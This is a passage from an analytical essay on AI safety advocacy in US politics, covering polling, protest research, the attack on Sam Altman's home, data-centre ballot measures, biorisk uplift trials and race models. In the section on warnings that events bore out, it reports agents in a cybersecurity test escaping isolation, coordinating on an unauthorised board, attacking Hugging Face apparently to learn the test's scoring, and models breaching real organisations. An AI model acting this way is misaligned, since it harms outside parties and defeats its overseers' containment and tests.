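Voters of both parties still want much the same outcome. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of Americans, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast. Around eight in ten adults, including most people in each party, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party was better at handling the issue. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted in the Miami Herald (2026), saw "real potential rewards to either party" that could persuade the public it had the right approach.

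Democrats and Republicans disagree about how serious the danger from AI is and what to give up to avoid it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead.

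International cooperation divides the parties too. A Fox News survey in May 2026 found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. This division is a serious problem for campaigns that seek a treaty, such as PauseAI US, because Senate approval requires a two-thirds majority. Domestic testing rules would face less resistance from voters.

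### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) made the fullest case against mass campaigning. Leicht wrote it two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long campaigned on extinction risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. He expected the book, PauseAI's protests and new money for organisers to produce a movement that would do more harm than good.

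Leicht thinks that people join a movement for a few broad ideas and a specific demand, and that they treat a change of demand as a betrayal, but useful AI policy has to change as the technology does. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, he thinks their demand would have been unworkable two years later. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because road deaths are easy to count. Nobody can measure how much a law has reduced the risk of extinction, so the leaders of an AI movement would have no agreed measure to justify a new demand.

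This is a good argument against slogans that name a particular model or technical threshold. PauseAI US's demand is less likely to become outdated, because it makes a halt depend on developers' ability to control AI. But such a general condition is difficult to turn into a bill.

Leicht also worries that other interests could capture the movement. Arguments about losing control of AI have never moved many voters, so organisers would have to recruit people who fear for their jobs, dislike technology companies or want to protect the environment. Those people may then decide what the movement asks for. Politicians could satisfy them with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk and still claim to have answered the public's demand for AI regulation.

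He also thinks that organised support would look fake. He thinks the Senate voted against the moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed ordinary voters opposed it, as they had heard from populists such as Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. A lawmaker who hears from 5,000 angry people assumes that many more feel the same. If donors paid to recruit the 5,000, the lawmaker can no longer assume this, and opponents can dismiss even the people who would have complained anyway.

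But the moratorium vote does not show that organised support fails, since safety donors did not organise the supporters Leicht has in mind. PauseAI campaigned against the moratorium, and he concedes in a footnote that opponents ignored this only because Bannon's effort was so much larger. Opponents have since made the accusation he predicted, most directly in the Stanford Review. In the same months, however, members of Congress were seeking out people who warn of extinction, so the accusation has not greatly reduced advocates' access so far.

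Finally, Leicht expects radicals to discredit moderates. Protests attract more coverage than policy papers, and few people know the field well enough to tell its groups apart. Shared funders also make it easy for critics to link a respectable institute to a protester who goes too far. He would prefer small organisations that each speak for a definite group, such as Encode, a youth organisation that worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse material.

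The usual reply is that politicians won't pass strong rules without public pressure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when voters care little about an issue, officials and interest groups decide it, and that in AI policy this favours the companies. Leicht answers that the public already supports regulation, so a lack of support isn't the obstacle. Support is broad, but a legislator who faces a hostile super PAC needs voters who will act on their opinion, and the low priority that voters gave AI in 2026 suggests that many would not. Leicht's argument is therefore much stronger against donors building one large movement than against making the case for AI safety in public.

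### Experiments on messages and protests

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings were most likely to make Americans act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last, and most demographic groups ranked it worst or second-worst. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

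The method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The researchers did not include a control group that saw no messages, and they did not check whether anyone signed a petition. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. They ran the test before the 2026 security incidents, which may have made talk of losing control of AI sound less remote. The winning theme may also have limits. In the focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely connected that fear to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

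The results leave campaigners with a difficult choice, because the messages that work best attract people who want protection for workers or children. Leicht expects other causes to take over in this way. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that general pressure will lead to rules that also cover catastrophic risks, but they did not test this.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every condition, people worried more about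 present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that one person can hold both concerns, but it doesn't settle whether such talk would distract Congress, as Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared. Legislators have limited time and staff, so a bill about one danger can displace a bill about another even if voters care about both.

Research on protest tactics comes from other movements. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported movements less when protesters blocked roads or damaged property, because they identified less with the protesters. In five of the six experiments, they also became less favourable to the cause itself.

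An extreme group can still help moderate groups in the same movement, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this with 2,772 participants in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, which covered the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group using radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

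Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate organisation. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose by about three percentage points. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events in those weeks could explain part of the rise.

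People disliked extreme tactics across very different causes, so they would probably dislike them in AI protests too. The benefit to moderate groups is less likely to carry over, because it depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart. Most people in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth long before Just Stop Oil existed, whereas few Americans could name an AI safety organisation. Leicht accepts that radical flanks can help, but he too doubts that groups with the same funders will look separate. None of these studies measured what legislators did or dealt with an attack on a person.

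### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Security staff put out the fire. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing in July, when new details about his mental health emerged. He had not been convicted at that point.

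The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that the suspect had published essays warning that AI would cause human extinction and had joined PauseAI's public Discord forum about two years earlier. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages and had no other involvement with the group. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), PauseAI also said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence.

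Reporters soon began covering the campaign groups. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, explained the difference between two organisations with similar names. Both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Readers' need for this explanation supports Leicht's view that the public cannot easily tell one AI group from another, let alone a protest group from a research institute.

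After a Molotov cocktail attack on his home, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called for less heated rhetoric but also described fear of AI as "justified" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some social media users pointed out that AI executives had often warned of disaster. It also quoted Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said the field should consider how to stop people from developing extremist ideas inspired by its debates.

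PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because people with real fears and no legitimate outlet may act alone. This is plausible, but the suspect had found a peaceful group and, if the charges are true, attacked anyway. One case can't show how often extinction warnings lead to violence or how often campaign groups prevent it. The attack did not noticeably weaken public concern, since many people still thought in September that AI was moving too fast. A second attack, or one that killed someone, could have a very different effect.

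### Whether hostility to AI helps

By the November elections, the largest popular movement about AI was opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local ballot measures and reports that voters chose limits in 40 of them. They passed five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

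Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though AI had ranked low among voters' priorities earlier in the year. Part of the difference may reflect a real change, but the NBC figure combines AI and data centres, so it can't show how many voters had AI itself in mind.

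Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement against data centers to Black-led groups in Memphis, who challenged pollution from an xAI facility, and to anger over utility bills. Citizens, not elected officials, introduced more than half of the measures. Leicht feared that other causes would capture a movement that safety donors had built. Instead, this movement arose independently of safety campaigners and has other aims, and safety groups now have to decide whether to join it.

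Most people who oppose data centres near them give reasons other than distrust of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 65% opposed building data centres in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and other utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and some of them had no particular fear of AI catastrophe.

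The new rules reflect those priorities. According to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, many measures cap a project's electricity demand, often at 25 megawatts, or pause construction for a fixed period, such as 180 days. These rules don't change how a company tests a model or who may use it. They could slow AI development slightly by making computing power scarcer, but demand remains strong and companies can build elsewhere.

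Republican voters' dislike of data centres is also a poor guide to their views on AI, since some may object only to having one built nearby. In the Talking Points Memo survey, 52% of Republicans opposed local data centres. But a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) found that nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause.

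Hostility to data centres may also deepen the partisan division over AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their community, but most opponents backed Democrats. In the Talking Points Memo survey, opponents preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still linked to Democratic support after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Many Democrats campaigned against data centres. If Democrats come to treat hostility to AI as part of their party's identity, Republican politicians will have more reason to defend the industry.

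The best evidence that public anger helps rules on catastrophic risk is Trahan's offer, soon after the election, to amend the FRONTIER Act in the states' favour. Voters had focused on electricity, water and noise, so anger about one part of the industry can evidently strengthen the position of legislators working on another. But the bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate, and Trahan's Republican co-sponsor had not accepted the change.

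## Overstated claims and undisclosed motives

Officials can't check most of what they hear about advanced AI, so they depend on people they trust. A senator who repeats an advocate's warning in a speech or builds a bill around it may look foolish if the warning turns out to be wrong. A senator may also learn from a journalist that the advocates who proposed a bill had a different reason for wanting it than the one they gave. In either case, the senator will probably discount what those advocates say next, even if it is true and urgent, and may also lose trust in groups that weren't involved.

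Biological weapons are the best test case because advocates made fairly specific claims about them in 2023 and researchers later tested similar claims.

### The 2023 claims about biological weapons

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., June 2023) described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens, outlined how to make them, and suggested that people without laboratory skills hire a contractor. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists had credibly identified such pathogens, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

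A month later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a more careful warning to a Senate subcommittee. Amodei (2023) said in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that current systems could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of those steps unless developers added safeguards.

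*Propaganda or Science*, an essay on LessWrong, attacks the evidence that openly released AI models could help people build biological weapons. It checks every citation on biological risk in a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some powerful models are too dangerous to release openly. The essay applies two tests. A model adds to the danger only if people can't easily get the same information elsewhere, and only if a lack of information is what stops them from building a weapon. If the obstacle is equipment or skill, a better-informed attacker will still fail.

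The citations were weak by these tests. The strongest led back to Anthropic's own conclusions, for which the company had published no data. Most of the others led back to the MIT exercise. Soice and colleagues had no comparison group of students using a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had helped. The essay also points out that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the papers the essay criticised, and accuses the foundation of paying for research that would always reach the same answer.

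*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reaches a similar view in calmer terms. It proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with existing tools. It judges the earlier biosecurity work incomplete by this standard, though it adds that an incomplete analysis may still be correct. It also cites two studies in which access to a language model did not significantly improve people's access to relevant information compared with the internet alone. Newspapers were less careful, and Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained that a glance at the headlines left the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone with bad intentions.

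Anthropic had a partial excuse for publishing so little, because a detailed account of where a model helps would-be attackers could itself be useful to them. But officials then have to rely on the word of a company that sells the models it was describing.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provided the comparison that critics wanted. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet without AI. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic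 sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Other results favoured the AI group slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed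 or more than doubled their chances.

The effect was small partly because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because video is a better way to learn how to handle cells.

The trial is much weaker evidence on the main outcome than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Like safety advocates, subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected higher success rates, predicting 12% and 27%.

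*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect when people worked only at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with just the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The study had only 57 participants, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, the contrast with the laboratory trial fits the critics' second test, because AI gave people knowledge but they still lacked the hands-on skill.

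High scores on knowledge tests had caused much of the alarm. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Participants in the trial could use o3, but few finished.

### What the trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Amodei's forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026, and their trial began just before it started, so we can't use the trial to judge whether he was right about the end of that period. They also warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

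GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes newer AI agents that can carry out some biological design work themselves, so novices have less need to ask good questions. Agents can also help experts test many more designs. The trial had no experts, and according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most biosecurity specialists worry more about a disgruntled virologist with AI than about an untrained person.

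The participants also did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or release anything. Including those steps could make AI's contribution look larger if AI is good at logistics, or smaller if the obstacles are mostly physical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat trial found a fivefold improvement, forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak only to double.

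AI companies have since become more cautious. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Opus 4.6 model but said it was unsure how test results translated into real-world help. That position is much more defensible than that of Soice and colleagues, who in 2023 predicted what language models would do based on one hour in a classroom.

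### Warnings that events bore out

Advocates also warned that AI systems would break into computers, and in 2026 some did. According to METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated for a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

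These events support some warnings more than others. In 2023, in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, Samin criticised an advocacy web page for claiming that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. He argued that a security expert would have dismissed this, since companies can use the same AI to find and fix their weaknesses first, and criminals gain little from shutting down the internet. Nothing that happened in 2026 supports the web page's claim.

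The Hugging Face incident was closer to a warning that officials found harder to accept. One commenter on Samin's essay compared the official view of AI to a powerful gun that also makes money. Governments would see why they should keep it away from criminals, the commenter argued, but would not consider that it might act by itself unless someone explained the possibility. No criminal directed the agents at Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, which is far from trying to take over the world. But they pursued a goal by breaking into a company unrelated to the test, and people worried about loss of control had predicted that kind of behaviour.

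AI safety advocates have raised several different alarms, so "crying wolf", which means repeating the same false one, describes their whole record poorly. The claim that chatbots would soon let untrained people make pandemic pathogens went well beyond its evidence and looked wrong in mid-2025. Agents have exceeded their instructions, as advocates warned, though the most extreme version of that warning, human extinction, remains untested. A warning can also seem false because people acted on it. Amodei assumed in his forecast that developers would take no precautions, and they have taken some.

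*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* leaves crying wolf off its main list. In a footnote, Schmied argues that many safety people are no longer overtly or confidently pessimistic, so they would not lose credibility if the worst predictions failed. This is true of careful speakers, but legislators also hear from confident pessimists. The House Science Committee's 2023 complaint about self-referential research suggests that weak studies did some damage to the whole field's credibility.

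The damage seems to have been modest, though. In early 2026, according to Transformer, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so officials had not stopped taking biological risk seriously. Congress's interest in extinction warnings after the Hugging Face attack also suggests the damage was limited. Hong and colleagues helped the field by publishing a disappointing main result, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that safety funders only pay for alarming answers. One of the trial's funders was an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and one of the trial's senior researchers works at METR.

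### The argument over closed-door work

A hidden motive damages trust more than a failed prediction, which people can at least examine as an error. An official who discovers that an advocate hid a motive has reason to doubt everything else the advocate said.

This is partly why Habryka has a low opinion of behind-the-scenes policy work. He explained his view in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with the user OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington and was recommending policies to officials there. They were responding to "Lying is Cowardice not Strategy", a post by the AI company Conjecture that accused many people in the field of hiding how worried they were.

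Habryka objected to advocates who asked friends not to mention their links to effective altruism, and to those who recruited like-minded people into important government posts while telling them to keep their connections quiet. He thought the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading funder of effective altruism, had given the public a good reason to ask about such ties. He feared that if officials discovered a hidden network, they would be unable to tell who belonged to it and would end up suspecting everyone. He did not object to everyone who leaves extinction out of a meeting. He often failed to explain his own work to contractors and donors, and he sympathised with people who found explaining not worth the trouble.

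Habryka gave the example of a senator who asked RAND's Jason Matheny how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might come. Matheny answered that he didn't know. Habryka took this as evasion, since the senator had already raised the subject and Matheny had no awkward explanation to make. But "I don't know" is also an honest answer to a question about dates and probabilities on which well-informed people disagree widely.

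OliviaJ defended some reticence, because explaining how AI could take over requires many steps, few of which bear directly on the policy an official is considering. She was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and then talk about terrorists or foreign adversaries, which she also considered real dangers. She had heard second-hand of one congressional office that took a person less seriously after they raised extinction, though she admitted this had not changed her mind much. But she also criticized her own side's calm language, because someone who thinks everyone might die but talks about balancing innovation and safety gives officials little idea of how worried they ought to be.

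Even Conjecture found candour difficult. In *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, a later dialogue, Habryka recalls that Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour asked him to delete comments on LessWrong, some of them critical of OpenAI, on the grounds that public criticism made diplomacy harder. OliviaJ says she heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture.

### Framing and concealment

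Official interest in AI safety comes and goes, which gives defenders of quieter advocacy a good reason to start with what officials already want. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone cites the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests several safety policies that would also serve other goals. A government could fund AI tools for developing vaccines, build up its ability to monitor what AI systems can do, or prepare for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. She insists that the other benefits must be real and rejects promoting safety policies under false pretences.

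An advocate worried about extinction can legitimately promote a policy for its other benefits, because an official who doesn't care about extinction still gets what the advocate promised. This becomes concealment when the advocate doesn't believe the stated reason, dodges a direct question about the real one, or asks other people to hide it. OliviaJ proposed nearly the same rule for links to effective altruism. She thought advocates need not volunteer them, but should answer honestly if asked and never ask others to play them down. Samin's essay suggests that a plan is bad if it would stop working once the officials involved read about the advocate's real worries in a newspaper.

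The biological claims show how arguing from a true but secondary reason can cause trouble. Suppose an advocate wants to restrict openly released models mainly because humans might lose control of them, but argues only from biological weapons. If a trial then suggests that novices gain little from AI help, the advocate has to introduce a new danger after the old one has faded, like the campaigners in Samin's jailbreak scenario. An advocate who had given both reasons from the start would still have the argument about loss of control.

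Some people who replied to Samin thought he worried too much about this. One argued that people in politics routinely say things because their side says them, so officials would hardly feel betrayed to learn that an advocate had a further motive. OliviaJ thought that Politico's revelations about the fellowships had blocked very little work. Politicians such as Cruz later made more use of the revelations than she could have known.

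A better argument for candour in the same discussion is that early warnings prepare people to understand later events. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, advocates who had openly warned about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes could point to those warnings, while advocates who had talked only about terrorists and China had to explain a danger they had never mentioned.

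## Warnings and China analysis that speed up the race

An accurate warning about AI can do harm if some of the people who believe it decide they want the technology. Someone who expects AI to outperform people at most mental work has reason to fear it, but also reason to build it before a rival does. Founders and investors chose to build it years before governments showed much interest.

### Companies that grew out of the warnings

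Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* gives no evidence for its claim about the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the people involved have supplied some. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel, who put money into the company. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

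In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind find funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's harshest critics, so Altman may have enjoyed saying this, but he was in a position to know. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because the pace of progress there alarmed them.

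Without the warnings, someone would probably still have built systems like today's. By 2012 researchers had shown that large neural networks trained on graphics chips could beat older methods, and Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. The warnings more likely changed the timing and the number of competitors. Google was reluctant to release its own chatbots until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, then hurried to catch up. Without OpenAI, that rush might have come later, though nobody can say by how much.

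Anthropic is a harder case. Its founders were already building large models at OpenAI, and most of them would probably have continued elsewhere. By leaving, they added a competitor, but one that has asked for regulation more often than most. Schmied says in a footnote that he no longer worries much about safety efforts slowing down only the more careful developers, partly because Anthropic has taken the lead. Whether that lead is good depends on whether other companies respond by becoming more careful or just by trying to catch up.

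Warnings may also have kept helping AI companies after they were founded. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said AGI was near gave these companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He thinks this may partly explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so aggressive towards Anthropic when Amodei resisted military uses such as mass surveillance. Hegseth then signed a contract with OpenAI.

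Marcus thought the predictions were wrong, and AI's progress during 2026 has weakened that part of his case. His claim about their effect doesn't depend on their being wrong, since true warnings can attract buyers just as well as false ones. A bigger problem for that claim is that the companies were saying the same things about their own products. By 2026, officials who wanted the models could also try them, and didn't need safety campaigners to tell them the models were useful.

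### The security dilemma

Samin predicted in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* that intelligence officials would hear advocates' claims about AI's capabilities ten times louder than their warnings about its dangers. One reason is that officials have to think about what other countries will do with those capabilities.

Two governments can end up in a race that neither wanted, a problem that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, a rival can't be sure that they are only defensive, so it responds with steps of its own. Those alarm the first state, and both end up less safe. In AI, the first step might be a large public investment in computing power, which looks much the same from abroad whether its purpose is to keep up or to dominate.

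*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why AI could make the dilemma worse. Officials can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and the tests for it are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Each may also fear that the other will suddenly leap ahead, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. A race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could therefore end in defeat by the other side or in war, and both countries could also lose control of the AI they had built.

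Because fear drives the security dilemma, what analysts tell governments matters. A report that the rival is close behind gives officials a reason to hurry, and the rival then sees them hurrying. But some rivalries are not security dilemmas. If China's leaders meant to dominate AI whatever the United States did, American restraint would only help them, and it would be useful for analysts to say so.

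### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

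A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The other important number is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 2, *e* is 1, and the teams' capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.2. The result depends on what the teams know.

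- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster.
- If each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that figure. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25%.
- If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that it leads by only 0.3. It lowers its safety to 0.3, because at any higher level the weaker team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. The risk is 70%.

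Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams could have, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and in this table ignorance never carries more risk than knowledge. But an American company already knows roughly how good its own models are. From analysis of Chinese progress it learns about its rival, which moves it from the middle row to the bottom one. That step adds about eight percentage points of risk in one case and four in another, changes nothing in a third, and lowers the risk by about 14 points when skill and enmity are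 both low, an exception the paper notes. So the model gives only modest support to the idea that reporting on a rival's AI is dangerous.

Enmity (*e*) affects the risk more than information about capabilities does. When everyone's capabilities are public, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 23% to 42% if *µ* is 2, and from 42% to 67% if *µ* is 1. In this model, an analyst who convinces officials that a Chinese success would be as bad as a catastrophe does more harm than one who accurately reports how good Chinese models are.

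The model doesn't include false information, but its formula suggests that an exaggerated report of a rival's progress would lead a team to take more risk. With *e* at 1, a team that leads by 0.8 accepts a 20% risk of disaster. If it wrongly believes that it leads by only 0.3, it accepts a 70% risk for no benefit. A correct report that the rival is far behind makes the leader safer.

Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With *µ* at 2, *e* at 1 and public capabilities, a third team raises it from 42% to 53%. This is a weak argument against founding OpenAI or Anthropic as a safer competitor, because every team in the model cares equally about safety, while the founders hoped that a more careful team would win.

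Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real companies or countries, and the assumption of a single winner may be wrong. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that AI competition has no finish line and that competitors quickly copy each other's knowledge. If the runner-up is only a few months behind, competitors have much less reason to cut corners.

### Race framing in Washington

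Race framing presents AI mainly as a contest between countries that one side must win. In a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that this framing could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encouraged cooperation.

By then, tech leaders were already warning that the US could fall behind China, and they did not need safety researchers to suggest the argument. Transformer reports that American fears of losing to China began in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In the same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep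 pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies.

People concerned with catastrophic risk had more influence on officials. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, worked there. *WIRED* traced the main work on the Biden administration's chip export controls to Matheny and others whose careers had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy.

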